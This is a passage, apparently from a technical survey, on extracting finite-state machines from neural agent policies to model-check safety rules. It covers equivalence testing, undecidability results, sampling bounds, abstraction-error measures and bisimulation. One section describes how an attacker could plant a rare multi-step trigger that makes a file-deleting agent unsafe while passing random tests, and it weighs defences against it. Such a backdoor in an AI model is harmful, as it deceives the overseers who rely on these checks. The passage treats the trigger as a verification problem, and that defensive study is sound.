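In another experiment on grammar 3, Muškardin counted how many tests it took to refute each hypothesis. Both random sampling and Random-W reached the five-state machine after a handful of tests, but random sampling then took 33,929 tests to refute it, while Random-W took 1,428. After that, Random-W never needed more than 124 tests to find the next distinguishing input, and usually needed fewer than 15. Random sampling needed more than 20,000 each time and stopped at 46 states, by which point Random-W had passed 400. Once the hypothesis includes a state where the network makes an error, Random-W can start tests from that state, and other errors tend to be nearby.

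Muškardin also tried to refute machines that the other searches had accepted. On a network trained on parentheses up to depth 5, the hidden-state search accepted a machine after only two distinguishing inputs. Random-W refuted that machine within five seconds, and a search tailored to the task did so in a few hundredths of a second. The tailored search favours inputs that change the hypothesis's state, so it tries many brackets and few letters. To refute a machine that random sampling had accepted, Random-W needed about 166 tests on average and the tailored search at most 14.

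Tests of this kind performed well on networks that others had trained. In *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) describe their winning entry in a competition to extract simple models from recurrent networks and transformers without knowing the networks' tasks. Of the 11 networks that accept or reject strings, five yielded machines with two to nine states. One of these, with eight states, made no errors on the competition's hidden test strings, yet stronger testing found two more states. A sixth network yielded an 18-state machine with an error rate of 0.0002%, and stronger testing found many distinguishing inputs that made the machine much larger. These corrections would have changed the competition score very little, but either could matter for a safety check.

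Hidden-state search quickly finds short, highly structured inputs, such as nested brackets, that random tests almost never produce. Random-W is better at finding rare errors near states that L\* has already found. An engineer with access to the network can run the hidden-state search until it accepts a machine, then run Random-W on that machine. The extra tests add little time when each one is only a short run of the network.

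### Deciding when to stop

A machine is suspicious if it has only one or two states and the task isn't that simple, or if the search accepts it within seconds, after few or no distinguishing inputs. In one of the 54 random-automata experiments that Weiss and colleagues ran, the search accepted a two-state machine for a network trained on a five-state automaton, which lowered the average fidelity in that group of three networks to about 93%. They noticed the problem by sampling strings, and suggest restarting with a finer first split.

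The engineer can also give the search at least one known run of the policy for every action, especially rare or dangerous ones. In the approval example, the search should receive a run that contains a deletion. Otherwise the hypothesis may have a single state where the agent never deletes anything, and pass every rule about deletions. Hand-written attempts to break the safety rule are also useful tests.

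The opposite problem is a machine that keeps growing. If its fidelity is high, the growth may mean that the policy is complicated. Weiss and colleagues trained a network on JSON lists, and after 400 seconds L\* had built a machine with 441 states. The intended language needs only a handful, but the machine agreed with the network on every string they sampled, so an engineer could still use it.

A machine that keeps growing with little gain in fidelity suggests that no small machine exists, or that L\* cannot find one in reasonable time. The extended version includes networks that had learned their ten-state targets poorly. For one group, raising the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds increased the average machine size from 116 to 810 states, but fidelity on short strings rose only from 84% to 89%. L\* spent most of the time filling its table, and a single refinement could take more than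 five minutes, whereas an equivalence query took less than 1.5 seconds on average. Weiss and colleagues suggest that TTT might do better. For one network in the competition, which had no recognisable structure, learning never finished, and stopping it later did not produce a more accurate machine.

In such cases the engineer has to impose a limit. Muškardin and colleagues used the KV algorithm because it adds states one at a time, so a limit on the number of rounds also limits the size of the machine. For three networks that no finite automaton seemed to match exactly, limits of 200 to 1,500 rounds produced machines with error rates of 0.007% to 0.014%. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019) uses a different stopping rule. It accepts the hypothesis once the most promising string left to test is longer than any that could have occurred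 in training. This saves time but is risky for an agent whose runs may be longer in use than in training.

If L\* runs out of time, the engineer should keep its last hypothesis and discard the machine built from the cells. For the networks that grew to 810 states, the hypothesis had a fidelity of up to 90%, compared with only about 66% for the cell machine. A machine with poor fidelity is too unreliable for a safety check, but its distinguishing inputs can still reveal faults, as "25.net" did, and can help the engineer choose what to add to the training data before retraining the policy.

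The engineer can also limit the search to part of the input space, as Muškardin suggests, for example to brackets nested no deeper than a fixed level. For the household robot, this could mean allowing only sequences in which the stove changes state a few times an hour. A smaller machine may then be enough, but it describes the policy only on those sequences. If the machine still keeps growing, the alphabet may be the cause, and the engineer should run the repeatability test.

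## What equivalence tests cannot establish

Both hidden-state search and Random-W can accept a wrong machine. Better searches will miss fewer differences, but no algorithm answers equivalence queries correctly for every recurrent network. Engineers can instead use random sampling, which gives a numerical guarantee, but only for the kind of inputs they sampled.

### The halting-problem argument

*Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of recurrent networks, whether the two assign the same probability to every string. The theorem assumes single-layer networks with rational weights, unlimited precision, ReLU activations (which replace negative numbers with zero) and a softmax output (which turns scores into probabilities). *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent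 Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves the same for a network and a probabilistic automaton, which is closer to the comparison that extraction needs.

Both proofs rely on the halting problem: no algorithm can tell, for every computer program, whether the program ever stops. A recurrent network with unlimited precision can run any program, because a single number can hold an entire memory. For example, the network can store the digits 1, 0, 1 as 1/4 + 0/16 + 1/64 = 17/64, and add or remove digits by simple arithmetic. The proof has four steps:

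1. Take any program and build a network that carries out one step of it for each symbol it reads. The network computes a number *h*, which is 1 at the step where the program stops and 0 at all other steps.
2. Let the network predict one of two next symbols, *a* or an end marker. The score of *a* is always 0, and the score of the end marker is *h*.
3. If the program never stops, the scores are always equal, so each symbol always has probability 0.5. If the program stops, the end marker's probability at that step is *e*/(*e* + 1), or about 0.73.
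4. Compare the network with a one-state machine that always gives both symbols probability 0.5. The two are equivalent exactly if the program never stops, so an algorithm for equivalence would solve the halting problem.

A jump from 0.5 to 0.73 is large, so the theorem does not depend on tiny numerical differences. It does not depend on probabilities either. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) proves that for networks that accept or reject strings, no algorithm can decide whether a network accepts at least one string. So no algorithm can decide in general whether such a network is equivalent to a one-state machine that rejects everything. This also rules out a general algorithm that checks policies directly, without extraction, because whether a policy ever deletes a file is the same kind of question.

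These theorems concern all networks of a given type. A proof may still exist for a particular network, and Papazov and colleagues came close to one for their adding machines.

### Weaker questions

Marzouk and de la Higuera also studied easier versions of the problem. An algorithm can compare the network with the automaton on strings up to a maximum length, but its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of digits in that maximum.

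Another option is to test only whether any string's probability differs between the two models by more than a tolerance *c*. This is decidable if each model's probabilities over all finite strings add up to 1. The algorithm compares the models string by string until the strings it has checked account for at least 1 − *c* of the probability in both. Every remaining string then has a probability of at most *c* in each model, so its two probabilities cannot differ by more than *c*.

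Almost nothing that happens late in a run affects the result of this test. In the halting example, the one-state machine assigns probability 1/2 to the empty string, 1/4 to *a*, 1/8 to *aa* and so on. With *c* = 0.01, the algorithm can finish after seven strings, so the network's predictions after the first seven don't affect the answer. Chen and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide whether a network's probabilities add up to 1, so an engineer may not know whether the test applies.

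Comparing a network with an automaton is still NP-hard when the test allows a tolerance and sets a maximum input length, even if the network stores each number in two bits. In this proof, the network does not use its memory. The difficulty comes from the automaton's random transitions, so the result does not show that comparing a network with a deterministic machine is equally hard.

### Finite precision

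Real computers store numbers with limited precision, which makes equivalence decidable. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) points out that a recurrent network with *D* hidden units of *k* bits each is a finite automaton with 2ᵏᴰ states. An algorithm can run the network and the machine side by side, as a model checker does with a machine and a rule, until it has checked every reachable pair of hidden vector and machine state. If the outputs agree for every pair, the two are equivalent.

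This search is useless as a general method because the network can have too many states. With 50 units of 32 bits, it can have 2¹⁶⁰⁰ states, or about 4 × 10⁴⁸¹. A computer checking a billion pairs per second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶ pairs. A particular network may reach far fewer hidden vectors, and if the search runs out of new pairs, its result is a proof. But nobody can promise in advance that the search will finish in a practical amount of time, because a network whose hidden state drifts slightly at every step may keep producing new vectors.

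Such a proof also applies only to one way of doing the arithmetic. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that a floating-point sum can depend on the order of the additions. The same weights may therefore produce a slightly different automaton on another chip that adds in a different order.

### Transformers

Transformers have similar limits. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether any input makes a given transformer accept. No algorithm can decide this for an idealised type of transformer that theorists often study, even if the number of bits used to store each value grows only with the logarithm of the input length. With a fixed number of bits, the question is decidable, but the worst-case time still grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. If the input is also limited to a moderate length, the problem becomes NP-complete.

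When precision is unlimited, no algorithm can decide for every transformer, even among very simple ones, whether some input produces a given output. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves this for softmax transformers with two attention layers and no information about the order of their inputs. Such a transformer can test whether the counts of different tokens in a text solve a polynomial equation, and no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a whole-number solution. The single-layer case is still open, according to *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026). That paper also shows that with finite arithmetic and a limit on input length, proving that a two-layer transformer never gives a certain output is co-NP-complete. Anyone who finds an input that produces the output can demonstrate it quickly,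 but there is no known quick way to prove that no such input exists.

Bergsträßer and colleagues studied transformers in which each attention head reads from exactly one position. Deciding whether two such transformers are equivalent takes memory that grows exponentially with their size, and probably doubly exponential time. Comparing two deterministic finite automata takes only polynomial time.

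Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) describe a more practical approach in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*. They work with C-RASP, a small programming language that captures much of what transformers can learn. A C-RASP program counts how often certain conditions have held so far and compares the counts. The team translated such programs into a language that existing model checkers can read, and checked whether two programs were equivalent. No method can succeed on every C-RASP program, but learning and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds in total on each of their benchmarks. However, existing translations into C-RASP start from idealised transformers. An engineer with a trained transformer has to learn the program from examples, so the program may differ from the transformer, just as an extracted machine may differ from its policy.

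Language models that write out intermediate reasoning are even harder to check. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that with this ability and a suitable encoding of positions, transformers can carry out any computation, so the halting-problem argument applies to them as well. A limited context window makes the number of states finite again, but far too large to search.

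### What random sampling guarantees

Angluin's 1987 paper on L\* includes a substitute for equivalence queries. The engineer draws input sequences independently from a probability distribution of their choice and accepts the hypothesis if it agrees with the policy on all of them.

Suppose the two disagree on more than a share ε of inputs. A single random input then misses the disagreement with probability below 1 − ε. The probability that *m* inputs all miss it is below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most *e*⁻ᵋᵐ. L\* may propose many hypotheses, and each one is a new chance to accept a bad machine. To keep the total risk below δ, the engineer can allow a risk of δ/2 for the first hypothesis, δ/4 for the second and δ/2ⁱ for the *i*-th, since these add up to at most δ. Setting *e*⁻ᵋᵐ equal to δ/2ⁱ gives the number of inputs for the *i*-th query:

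*m*ᵢ = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + *i* ln 2).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first query needs 369 inputs and the tenth needs 993. If L\* accepts a machine in this way, the engineer can be 95% confident that it disagrees with the policy on at most 1% of inputs. *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015) calls such a machine by its standard name, "probably approximately correct". *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) stresses that this guarantee is weaker than the exact match that L\* guarantees with true equivalence queries.

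The count does not depend on the size or architecture of the network, so *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* can use it for any network that accepts or rejects inputs. But the 1% bound applies only to the distribution the engineer drew the inputs from. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) uses a common distribution that picks each symbol at random and stops with a fixed probability *p* before each new one. With *p* = 0.1, the average length is nine symbols, and only about 0.5% of inputs have 50 symbols or more. A machine could be wrong about all of those longer inputs and still meet the 1% bound. If the agent normally runs for hundreds of steps, the bound gives almost no information about how the agent behaves in use.

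### Testing the rule directly

An engineer who only wants to know whether the policy breaks a rule can skip extraction and test the policy on random inputs. If the policy broke the rule on more than 1% of inputs, the chance of seeing no violation in 300 runs would be below 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So 300 runs without a violation give the same 1% bound and 95% confidence.

Extraction also gives this bound, but in more steps. If the model checker proves that the machine obeys the rule, the policy can break the rule only on inputs where it disagrees with the machine. So if they disagree on at most 1% of inputs, the policy breaks the rule on at most 1%. Khmelnitsky and colleagues prove the same form of guarantee for direct testing and for their own extraction-based method.

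An advantage of extraction is that its bound covers every rule the machine obeys, including rules the engineer thinks of later. Testing 100 rules directly, with 95% confidence in all the results together, takes about 760 runs instead of 300, which is still fewer than the 993 inputs the tenth hypothesis needs.

Extraction mainly adds a complete candidate machine, one that predicts the policy's output on every input. A model checker can search all of it and find a specific run that might break the rule on the network. Whenever L\* proposes a hypothesis, Khmelnitsky and colleagues first check it against the rule. If the model checker finds a violating run, they replay it on the network. If the network also breaks the rule, the search ends. Otherwise, the run goes back to L\* as a distinguishing input. They sample random inputs only if the hypothesis obeys the rule.

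They compared this with direct testing and with extracting a complete machine before checking it. They trained 30 recurrent networks on random automata and wrote 138 rules for them. Each attempt had a ten-minute limit.

| Method | Rules with a violation found | Average time (seconds) | Average length of violating run | Average number of membership queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the rule directly | 122 | 92 | 111 | 286,063 |
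| Extract first, then check | 30 | 444 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Check every hypothesis | 109 | 21 | 11 | 28,318 |

Direct testing found the most violations. Checking every hypothesis found nearly as many with a tenth of the queries, and its violating runs were about a tenth as long, which makes them easier to understand. Extracting first did worst, probably because L\* spent most of the time on details irrelevant to the rule. The final machines from extracting first had 319 states on average, compared with 26 from checking every hypothesis.

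The machines also helped the team generalise from single failures. In one case, the input *abcee* broke the rule, and the machine had a loop on *abce*. The team repeated this loop between 1 and 100 times before the final *e*, and the network broke the rule every time. They found repeatable faults of this kind for 81 of the 109 violations.

Random testing is fast enough when faults are common. On seven networks trained to recognise chains of contact between people, direct testing and checking every hypothesis each found a violation in about half a second on average. Faults that random inputs almost never trigger are much harder to find.

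### A fault with a long trigger

Suppose the file-deleting agent needs *k* approvals in a row, instead of two, before it starts to delete on every request. The two-state hypothesis, with states *no approval* and *approved*, still describes its normal behaviour correctly. The shortest input that exposes the hypothesis's mistake is *k* approvals followed by two requests, like *ggdd* in the original example. No other input of *k* + 2 symbols exposes it.

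For *k* = 20, only one of the 2²² = 4,194,304 possible inputs of length 22 distinguishes the policy from the two-state machine. If the engineer draws 369 inputs at random, the chance of including that one is about 1 in 11,000. Even among random sequences of 100 symbols, only about one in 26,000 contains 20 approvals in a row. L\* will therefore almost certainly accept the two-state machine, which passes the safety check.

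The sampling guarantee still holds in this case. The machine agrees with the policy on more than 99.9999% of inputs of length 22, far better than the 99% the engineer asked for. But the policy is unsafe, and anyone who knows about the fault can trigger it at will.

This matters most if someone planted the trigger deliberately. An accidental fault may also show up on inputs that are easier to find, as the errors in Muškardin's networks often did, but an attacker can choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try and train the policy to behave normally on every input that nearly matches it. After 19 approvals, nothing in the agent's outputs suggests that one more will change its behaviour. Each extra approval in the trigger adds one state to the policy but doubles the number of inputs of the required length.

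In theory, a trigger can be too long for any test to run. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct transformers whose size grows only polynomially with a number *n*, but whose shortest accepted input has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols, a number with 309 digits when *n* = 10. No user could enter such an input either, so the dangerous triggers are those short enough to type but too rare to find by chance.

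### Narrowing the gap

An engineer with access to the hidden state can look for signs of the trigger before it takes effect. The approval policy has to store its progress, so its hidden vector after 19 approvals must differ from the one after a single approval. Hidden-state search may put the two in different cells and keep exploring. This assumes that the policy is a recurrent network and that the difference is large enough to detect. The halting-problem construction shows how much information can be stored in the later digits of one number, where an attacker might hide a counter.

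The W-method can prove that the extracted machine is equivalent to the policy if the engineer can justify a bound on how many extra states the policy has. If the engineer knows that the approval policy has at most 21 states, about 4.2 million tests are enough to decide whether the two are equivalent. Numerical precision gives a bound, but for 50 units stored as 32-bit numbers it is 2¹⁶⁰⁰ states. A network with a discrete memory has a much smaller bound, but the engineer can usually read its transitions directly.

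It can be easier to limit the length of runs. If the system clears the agent's memory after every ten inputs, a trigger that requires 20 approvals can never take effect. With two input symbols there are only 1,024 sequences of ten inputs, so the engineer can test them all. This assumes that the reset clears everything, including any notes or files the agent can read later, and that the agent can do its job with such a short memory.

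Another response is to draw the test inputs from deployment, so that ε applies to real use. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) proposes a similar framework, in which a reference language model supplies realistic inputs, and derives how many samples learning requires. If nobody gives 20 approvals in a row, the fault will do no harm. But this approach assumes that future inputs will resemble past ones, and an attacker who knows the trigger will supply it deliberately.

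Even without an attacker, 1% may be far too much. An agent that completes a million runs a day could break the rule in 10,000 of them and still meet the bound. To lower that limit to one run a day, the engineer would need about 3.7 million recorded inputs for the first hypothesis alone, and the policy would have to agree with the machine on every one.

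## Measuring abstraction error

Engineers measure abstraction error in several ways, and a machine can score well on any of them and still be useless for a safety check. For example, a 1% limit on disagreements between the policy and the machine counts every disagreement equally, but a safety check also depends on where they occur and on which of the two takes the dangerous action.

### What the common measures hide

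*Agreement per step* is the share of steps at which the machine and the policy choose the same action. Frequent actions dominate this figure. If the file-deleting agent deletes files at 1% of its steps, a one-state machine that never deletes can agree with it at 99% of steps. That machine also satisfies every rule that restricts deletions.

*Agreement on whole sequences* counts a run only if the machine and policy agree throughout. This is stricter, but the result depends on the length of the test runs. For example, Wang and colleagues' half-trained network for Tomita grammar 4 matched its machine on short strings but on almost no long ones. The measure also counts a run with one harmless difference the same as a run with fifty dangerous ones.

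*Difference in reward* compares the average scores of the machine and the policy when each controls the agent. Very different behaviour can produce the same score, as Danesh and colleagues found when fixed lists of actions matched the scores of their Atari policies. The average also barely changes when disasters are rare. If the policy crashes in one run in 1,000 and each crash loses 100 points, leaving the crashes out of the machine changes the average score by only 0.1 points.

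For machines learned from logs, engineers can borrow two measures from process mining, which reconstructs business processes from records. *Replay fitness* is the share of a log that the machine can follow. A machine with a single state and a loop for every action can follow any log, so its replay fitness is always perfect, although it contains no information about the policy. *Precision* measures how much the machine rules out. One common version compares the actions that the machine allows at each point in the log with the actions that the log contains there. If an agent has ten tools and uses an average of two at any given point, the one-state machine has a precision of 20%.

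A prefix tree that only lists the recorded runs has the opposite fault. It scores 100% on both measures for those runs, but it cannot follow a run that differs from all of them. Engineers should therefore compute replay fitness on runs withheld from the learning algorithm.

### How error grows with the length of a run

Suppose the machine and the policy agree on 99% of steps and disagreements are independent. Then about 63% of 100-step runs contain at least one disagreement (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). For 99% of these runs to contain none, the two would have to agree on 99.99% of steps.

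Real errors are rarely independent, because a machine tends to repeat the same mistake whenever it returns to the same state. If one run in 100 is wrong at every step and the others are perfect, agreement per step is 99% and only 1% of runs contain a disagreement. Agreement per step is also 99% if every run has 100 steps and exactly one error, but then all the runs contain a disagreement. The engineer therefore has to test whole runs of realistic length. In a closed loop, one early disagreement can also put the agent in a different state, so that everything after it differs.

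For machines with probabilities, the usual measure is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. If the policy continues with probability 0.9 and stops with probability 0.1, and the machine has 0.85 and 0.15, the distance is 0.05. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove how such errors accumulate. If the machine can match every step of the policy to within ε, the probability of any event within *H* steps differs between the two by at most

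1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ ≤ *H*ε.

No smaller bound holds in general. If the policy crashes with probability ε at each step and the machine never crashes, their crash probabilities after *H* steps differ by exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ. With ε = 0.01 and 100 steps, the difference is again 63%. Without a deadline, the policy eventually crashes with probability 1, however small ε is, while the machine's crash probability stays 0.

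The limit ε has to hold in every state the policy and the machine can reach, so an average over typical runs is not enough. It also has to cover error in the environment model. If the machine's action probabilities are off by at most 0.0002 and the environment model's transitions by at most 0.0001, the combined error per step can be as much as 0.0003.

### Checking a 5% limit

Suppose a model checker computes a 2% risk of a crash within 100 steps, and the rule allows 5%. The policy's own risk could be as high as 2% + 100ε, so the result guarantees that the policy meets the rule only if ε is at most 0.0003. The exact formula raises this limit only to 0.000305. In Bian and Abate's interpretation, an observer who sees a single 100-step run at this limit and has to guess whether the policy or the machine produced it would be right at most 51.5% of the time.

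It takes a lot of data to show that ε is this small. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating one probability to within ε with 95% confidence takes

ln(2/0.05) / (2ε²)

samples, which is about 20 million for ε = 0.0003. A machine with 50 unknown probabilities would need about two billion samples for all the estimates to hold together. For rare events, fewer samples are enough. If the true probability is about 0.5%, a standard normal approximation gives roughly 210,000. But these are samples of one particular transition, so the agent has to visit the same state that many times.

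Estimating the crash risk directly takes far fewer steps. To measure the policy's 100-step risk to within three percentage points, the engineer needs about 2,050 runs, or 205,000 steps. Errors can add up or cancel out within a run, and the direct estimate reflects both, whereas the bound *H*ε covers the worst case, in which they all add up. A per-step bound is worth the extra steps mainly when the engineer wants to check many rules or cannot run the policy in its environment again.

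### Missing and extra behaviour

Suppose an engineer compares two machines with the file-deleting agent on 1,000 runs, and each machine mispredicts the agent's behaviour on ten, so both have a fidelity of 99%. In the first machine's ten errors, the agent deletes a file without approval but the machine predicts that it does nothing. Because this machine lacks the dangerous behaviour, it passes the check although the agent is unsafe. The second machine's ten errors are predictions of unapproved deletions that the agent never makes, which cause a false alarm.

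With a deterministic machine, every disagreement is both kinds of error, since the machine lacks the agent's true action and contains a false one. For safety, the engineer needs to know which of the two actions breaks the rule. A simple check is to sort the test runs by whether the agent broke the rule and whether the machine predicted it. If the agent broke the rule in ten runs and the machine predicted none of them, it missed every violation despite its 99% fidelity.

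This comparison requires test runs in which the agent breaks the rule. If there are none, the engineer can still count missing behaviour of any kind, such as actions in held-back logs that the machine does not allow. A useful machine must allow everything the policy does, but it must also rule out much of what the policy never does. A one-state machine that allows everything has no missing behaviour, but it fails every rule that forbids an action.

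### Errors in rare states

If the agent visits a state once in 100,000 steps, the machine could be wrong there every time and lose only 0.001 percentage points of per-step agreement. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example where such errors lead to a bad decision. The agent almost never takes an action that leads to a harmful region, so errors about that region barely affect the model's average loss. The model gives one state there a reward of 20, although the true reward is negative. An algorithm that uses this model to plan a better policy will send the agent into the harmful region.

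The engineer should therefore report the agreement for each state of the machine separately and look at the worst states. States with too few visits need more tests, and there are several ways to get them:

- **Start near the danger.** In a simulator, the engineer can save a situation just before an accident and start many runs from it. A policy with memory also needs the hidden state from that moment.
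- **Make rare events common and correct for it.** Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road in 0.1% of real runs, and the engineer raises this to 10%. Each run with a pedestrian then counts as 0.01 runs in the final estimate, and each run without one as 1.11. Statisticians call this importance sampling.
- **Work in stages.** If an accident requires four events in a row, each with probability 0.1, only one run in 10,000 reaches it. The engineer can instead copy the runs that reach each stage, continue from there, and multiply the four estimated probabilities.

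The same idea can improve training. When Delgrange and colleagues trained an encoder to group observations into states, they replayed transitions from rarely used groups more often. In one experiment with ordinary replay, the encoder put all the observations into only two groups.

All these methods depend on someone suspecting where the danger lies, so they are little help against a fault like the 20-approval trigger.

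### Simulation relations and bisimulation distance

A safety verdict on the machine also holds for the policy if the machine can match every move of the policy. Computer scientists call this match a *simulation relation*. It rules out missing behaviour but permits extra behaviour. A *bisimulation* requires the match in both directions, which rules out both. When transitions are probabilistic, two states are bisimilar if they agree on the relevant facts and have the same probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states.

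Exact bisimulation is too strict for learned machines because an arbitrarily small change to one probability can break it, as Spork, Baier and colleagues point out in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024). They compare several versions that allow a tolerance ε. A version that merges states into groups must treat similarity as transitive, so that two states that both resemble a third also count as similar to each other. For two such versions, Spork and colleagues prove that deciding whether two Markov chains match is NP-complete. The version behind Bian and Abate's bound does not require transitivity, and an algorithm can find all the similar pairs among *n* states in time that grows as *n*⁷.

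Bian and Abate also warn about a looser definition in the literature, under which chains of similar states can make the error reach 1 within two steps, however small ε is. For example, 101 states might have probabilities of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1 of crashing at the next step. Each state is within 0.01 of its neighbour, so a method that links neighbours puts them all in one group. The policy can then move to the state that always crashes while the machine moves to the one that never does, and these count as the same move under the definition.

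A *bisimulation distance* replaces the yes-or-no question with a number. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) gives the standard definition for states with rewards:

*d*(*s*, *t*) = |*R*(*s*) − *R*(*t*)| + γ · *W*(*s*, *t*).

Here *R* is the immediate reward, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later differences less weight. *W* is the smallest average distance *d* that can be achieved by pairing the states that can follow *s* with those that can follow *t*, in proportion to their probabilities. The version for safety rules leaves out rewards. Its distance is 1 if two states differ on a fact in the rule, and γ · *W* otherwise.

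Suppose the policy crashes with probability 0.05 at each step and the machine with probability 0.02, and both otherwise continue as before. In the best pairing, both crash with probability 0.02, both continue with probability 0.95, and only the policy crashes with probability 0.03. With γ = 0.99, the distance between the two is *d* = 0.99 × (0.03 × 1 + 0.95*d*), which gives *d* = 0.5. This limits how far any discounted probability can differ. The discounted crash probabilities are in fact 0.83 and 0.66. (Discounting counts a crash at step 100 as only 0.37 of a crash, so these figures understate late failures.)

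### Distilled models with a bound on their error

For continuous environments, nobody can compute this distance directly. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) shows how to bound it by running the agent. The method trains three parts on runs of an existing policy: an encoder that turns each observation into a code of 9 to 16 bits, a small environment model that gives the probability of each next code, and a new policy that chooses actions from the code alone. A model checker can then examine the small model together with the new policy. The guarantees cover only the new policy, so an engineer who relies on them has to deploy that policy instead of the original.

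The method assumes that the policy has no memory, that the environment's next state depends only on the current state and action, and that rewards are bounded. It also assumes that the agent keeps returning to every state, which holds for tasks that restart after each episode. Finally, the encoder must preserve every fact in the rule, which Delgrange and colleagues ensure by reserving some bits of the code for them.

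The bound depends on the *transition loss L*, which is the total variation distance between the real next code and the model's prediction, averaged over the states that the new policy visits. The average bisimulation distance between a real state and its code, based on the facts in the rule, is at most

γ*L* / (1 − γ).

To estimate *L*, they run the new policy, record the probability the model gave to each code that came next, and subtract the average from 1. About 33,000 steps are enough to get within 0.01 of *L* with 99.5% confidence.

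The later *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) checked policies for five standard control tasks, using a training method that was up to ten times faster. Depending on the task, failure meant reaching an unsafe position, missing the goal, or not staying in a safe region. The paper used γ = 0.99, so the bound in the last column is 99 times the transition loss.

| Task | States in the small model | Transition loss | Discounted failure probability in the model | Bound on the average error |
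|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.40 | 3.2% | 40 |
| Mountain Car | 1,024 | 0.38 | 0% | 38 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 0.2% | 64 |
| Lunar Lander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 7.0% | 13 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 3.5% | 53 |

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so a bound of 13 or more doesn't rule out any possible error. To guarantee an average error of at most three percentage points, the transition loss would have to be 0.0003, over 400 times smaller than the lowest loss in the table. This is the same limit as in the 5% example, because a discount factor of 0.99 works roughly like a 100-step horizon.

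The models may be much better than these bounds suggest, because the estimate of *L* counts real randomness as error. If the environment flips a fair coin and the model correctly predicts 50% for each side, the estimated loss is 0.5, although the true loss is zero. The discounted rewards in the model and in the real task also differed by only 0.04 to 4.3, on a scale that can run from −50 to 50. But a small difference in reward can hide rare failures.

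The guarantee is even weaker for rare states. Delgrange and colleagues also bound the distance between two states that share a code, but this bound contains the inverse of how often the agent visits each state. If the agent spends one step in 100,000 in each, the bound is 200,000 times the bound for the average.

### Successors and changing conditions

A rule usually concerns runs from the start of a task, which a bound on the average state does not cover. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) prove a bound for such runs in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, but it multiplies the transition loss by the average episode length and by 1/(1 − γ). With a loss of 0.48, the lowest they report, episodes of 100 steps and γ = 0.99, the bound is 4,800.

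Delgrange and colleagues tested the method in a maze of rooms with moving enemies, where a planner chooses which of four small policies controls the agent in each room. In a nine-room maze with three lives, the model predicted a discounted success probability of 0.43, but the measured value over 30 runs was 0.01. Without discounting, the agent succeeded in 70% of runs, so the model's error was probably mainly in how long the agent takes. The model's value was too high in all five mazes, by factors of about 2 to 760. They nevertheless describe the predictions as close to the observed values.

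The same paper shows that a guarantee may no longer hold if the planner sends the agent into a room through different doors, or at different times, than in training. In the worst case, the loss measured in training is unrelated to the loss in use. If the agent enters only at places that training covered, a bound exists, but it contains the largest ratio between the old and new entry probabilities, raised to the power of the number of states. For a ratio of 1.1 and 1,000 states, this factor is about 10⁴¹.

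Retraining the policy has a similar effect, since the new policy may visit states where the model is poor. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange and colleagues therefore limit how much each update can change the probability of any action. They prove that the model's error then stays bounded if its losses are small. On 57 Atari games, the resulting algorithm scored as well as or better than standard ones, but these scores don't guarantee safety.

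Other recent work aims to make the grouping of states more reliable. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) proves that its training objective produces a bisimulation if training reaches the best possible solution and the network can represent an exact bisimulation. Engineers cannot normally confirm either condition for a trained network. *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (2025) bounds the gap between the true and learned distance when the agent sees only part of its surroundings, as is usual for policies with memory.

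Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, calls current estimates of abstraction error "conservative and often static". In his example, a warehouse robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor finds a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has rarely been there and has not met the forklifts that use it. He proposes estimating the error separately for each region, updating it as the robot collects data, and having the verifier treat the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough evidence. In an extracted machine, the engineer could do the same by letting every rarely visited state lead to any action, as with blank entries in a transition table, and removing this freedom as tests accumulate.

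## Model-checking the machine and interpreting the result

To check an extracted machine, the engineer combines it with a model of the environment, writes the rule as a formula and runs a probabilistic model checker such as PRISM or Storm. The computation is routine if the combined model is small enough. A failed check can be due to the policy itself or to an error in the machine or the environment model, and a pass means only that the machine satisfies the rule in the modelled environment.

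### Building the combined model

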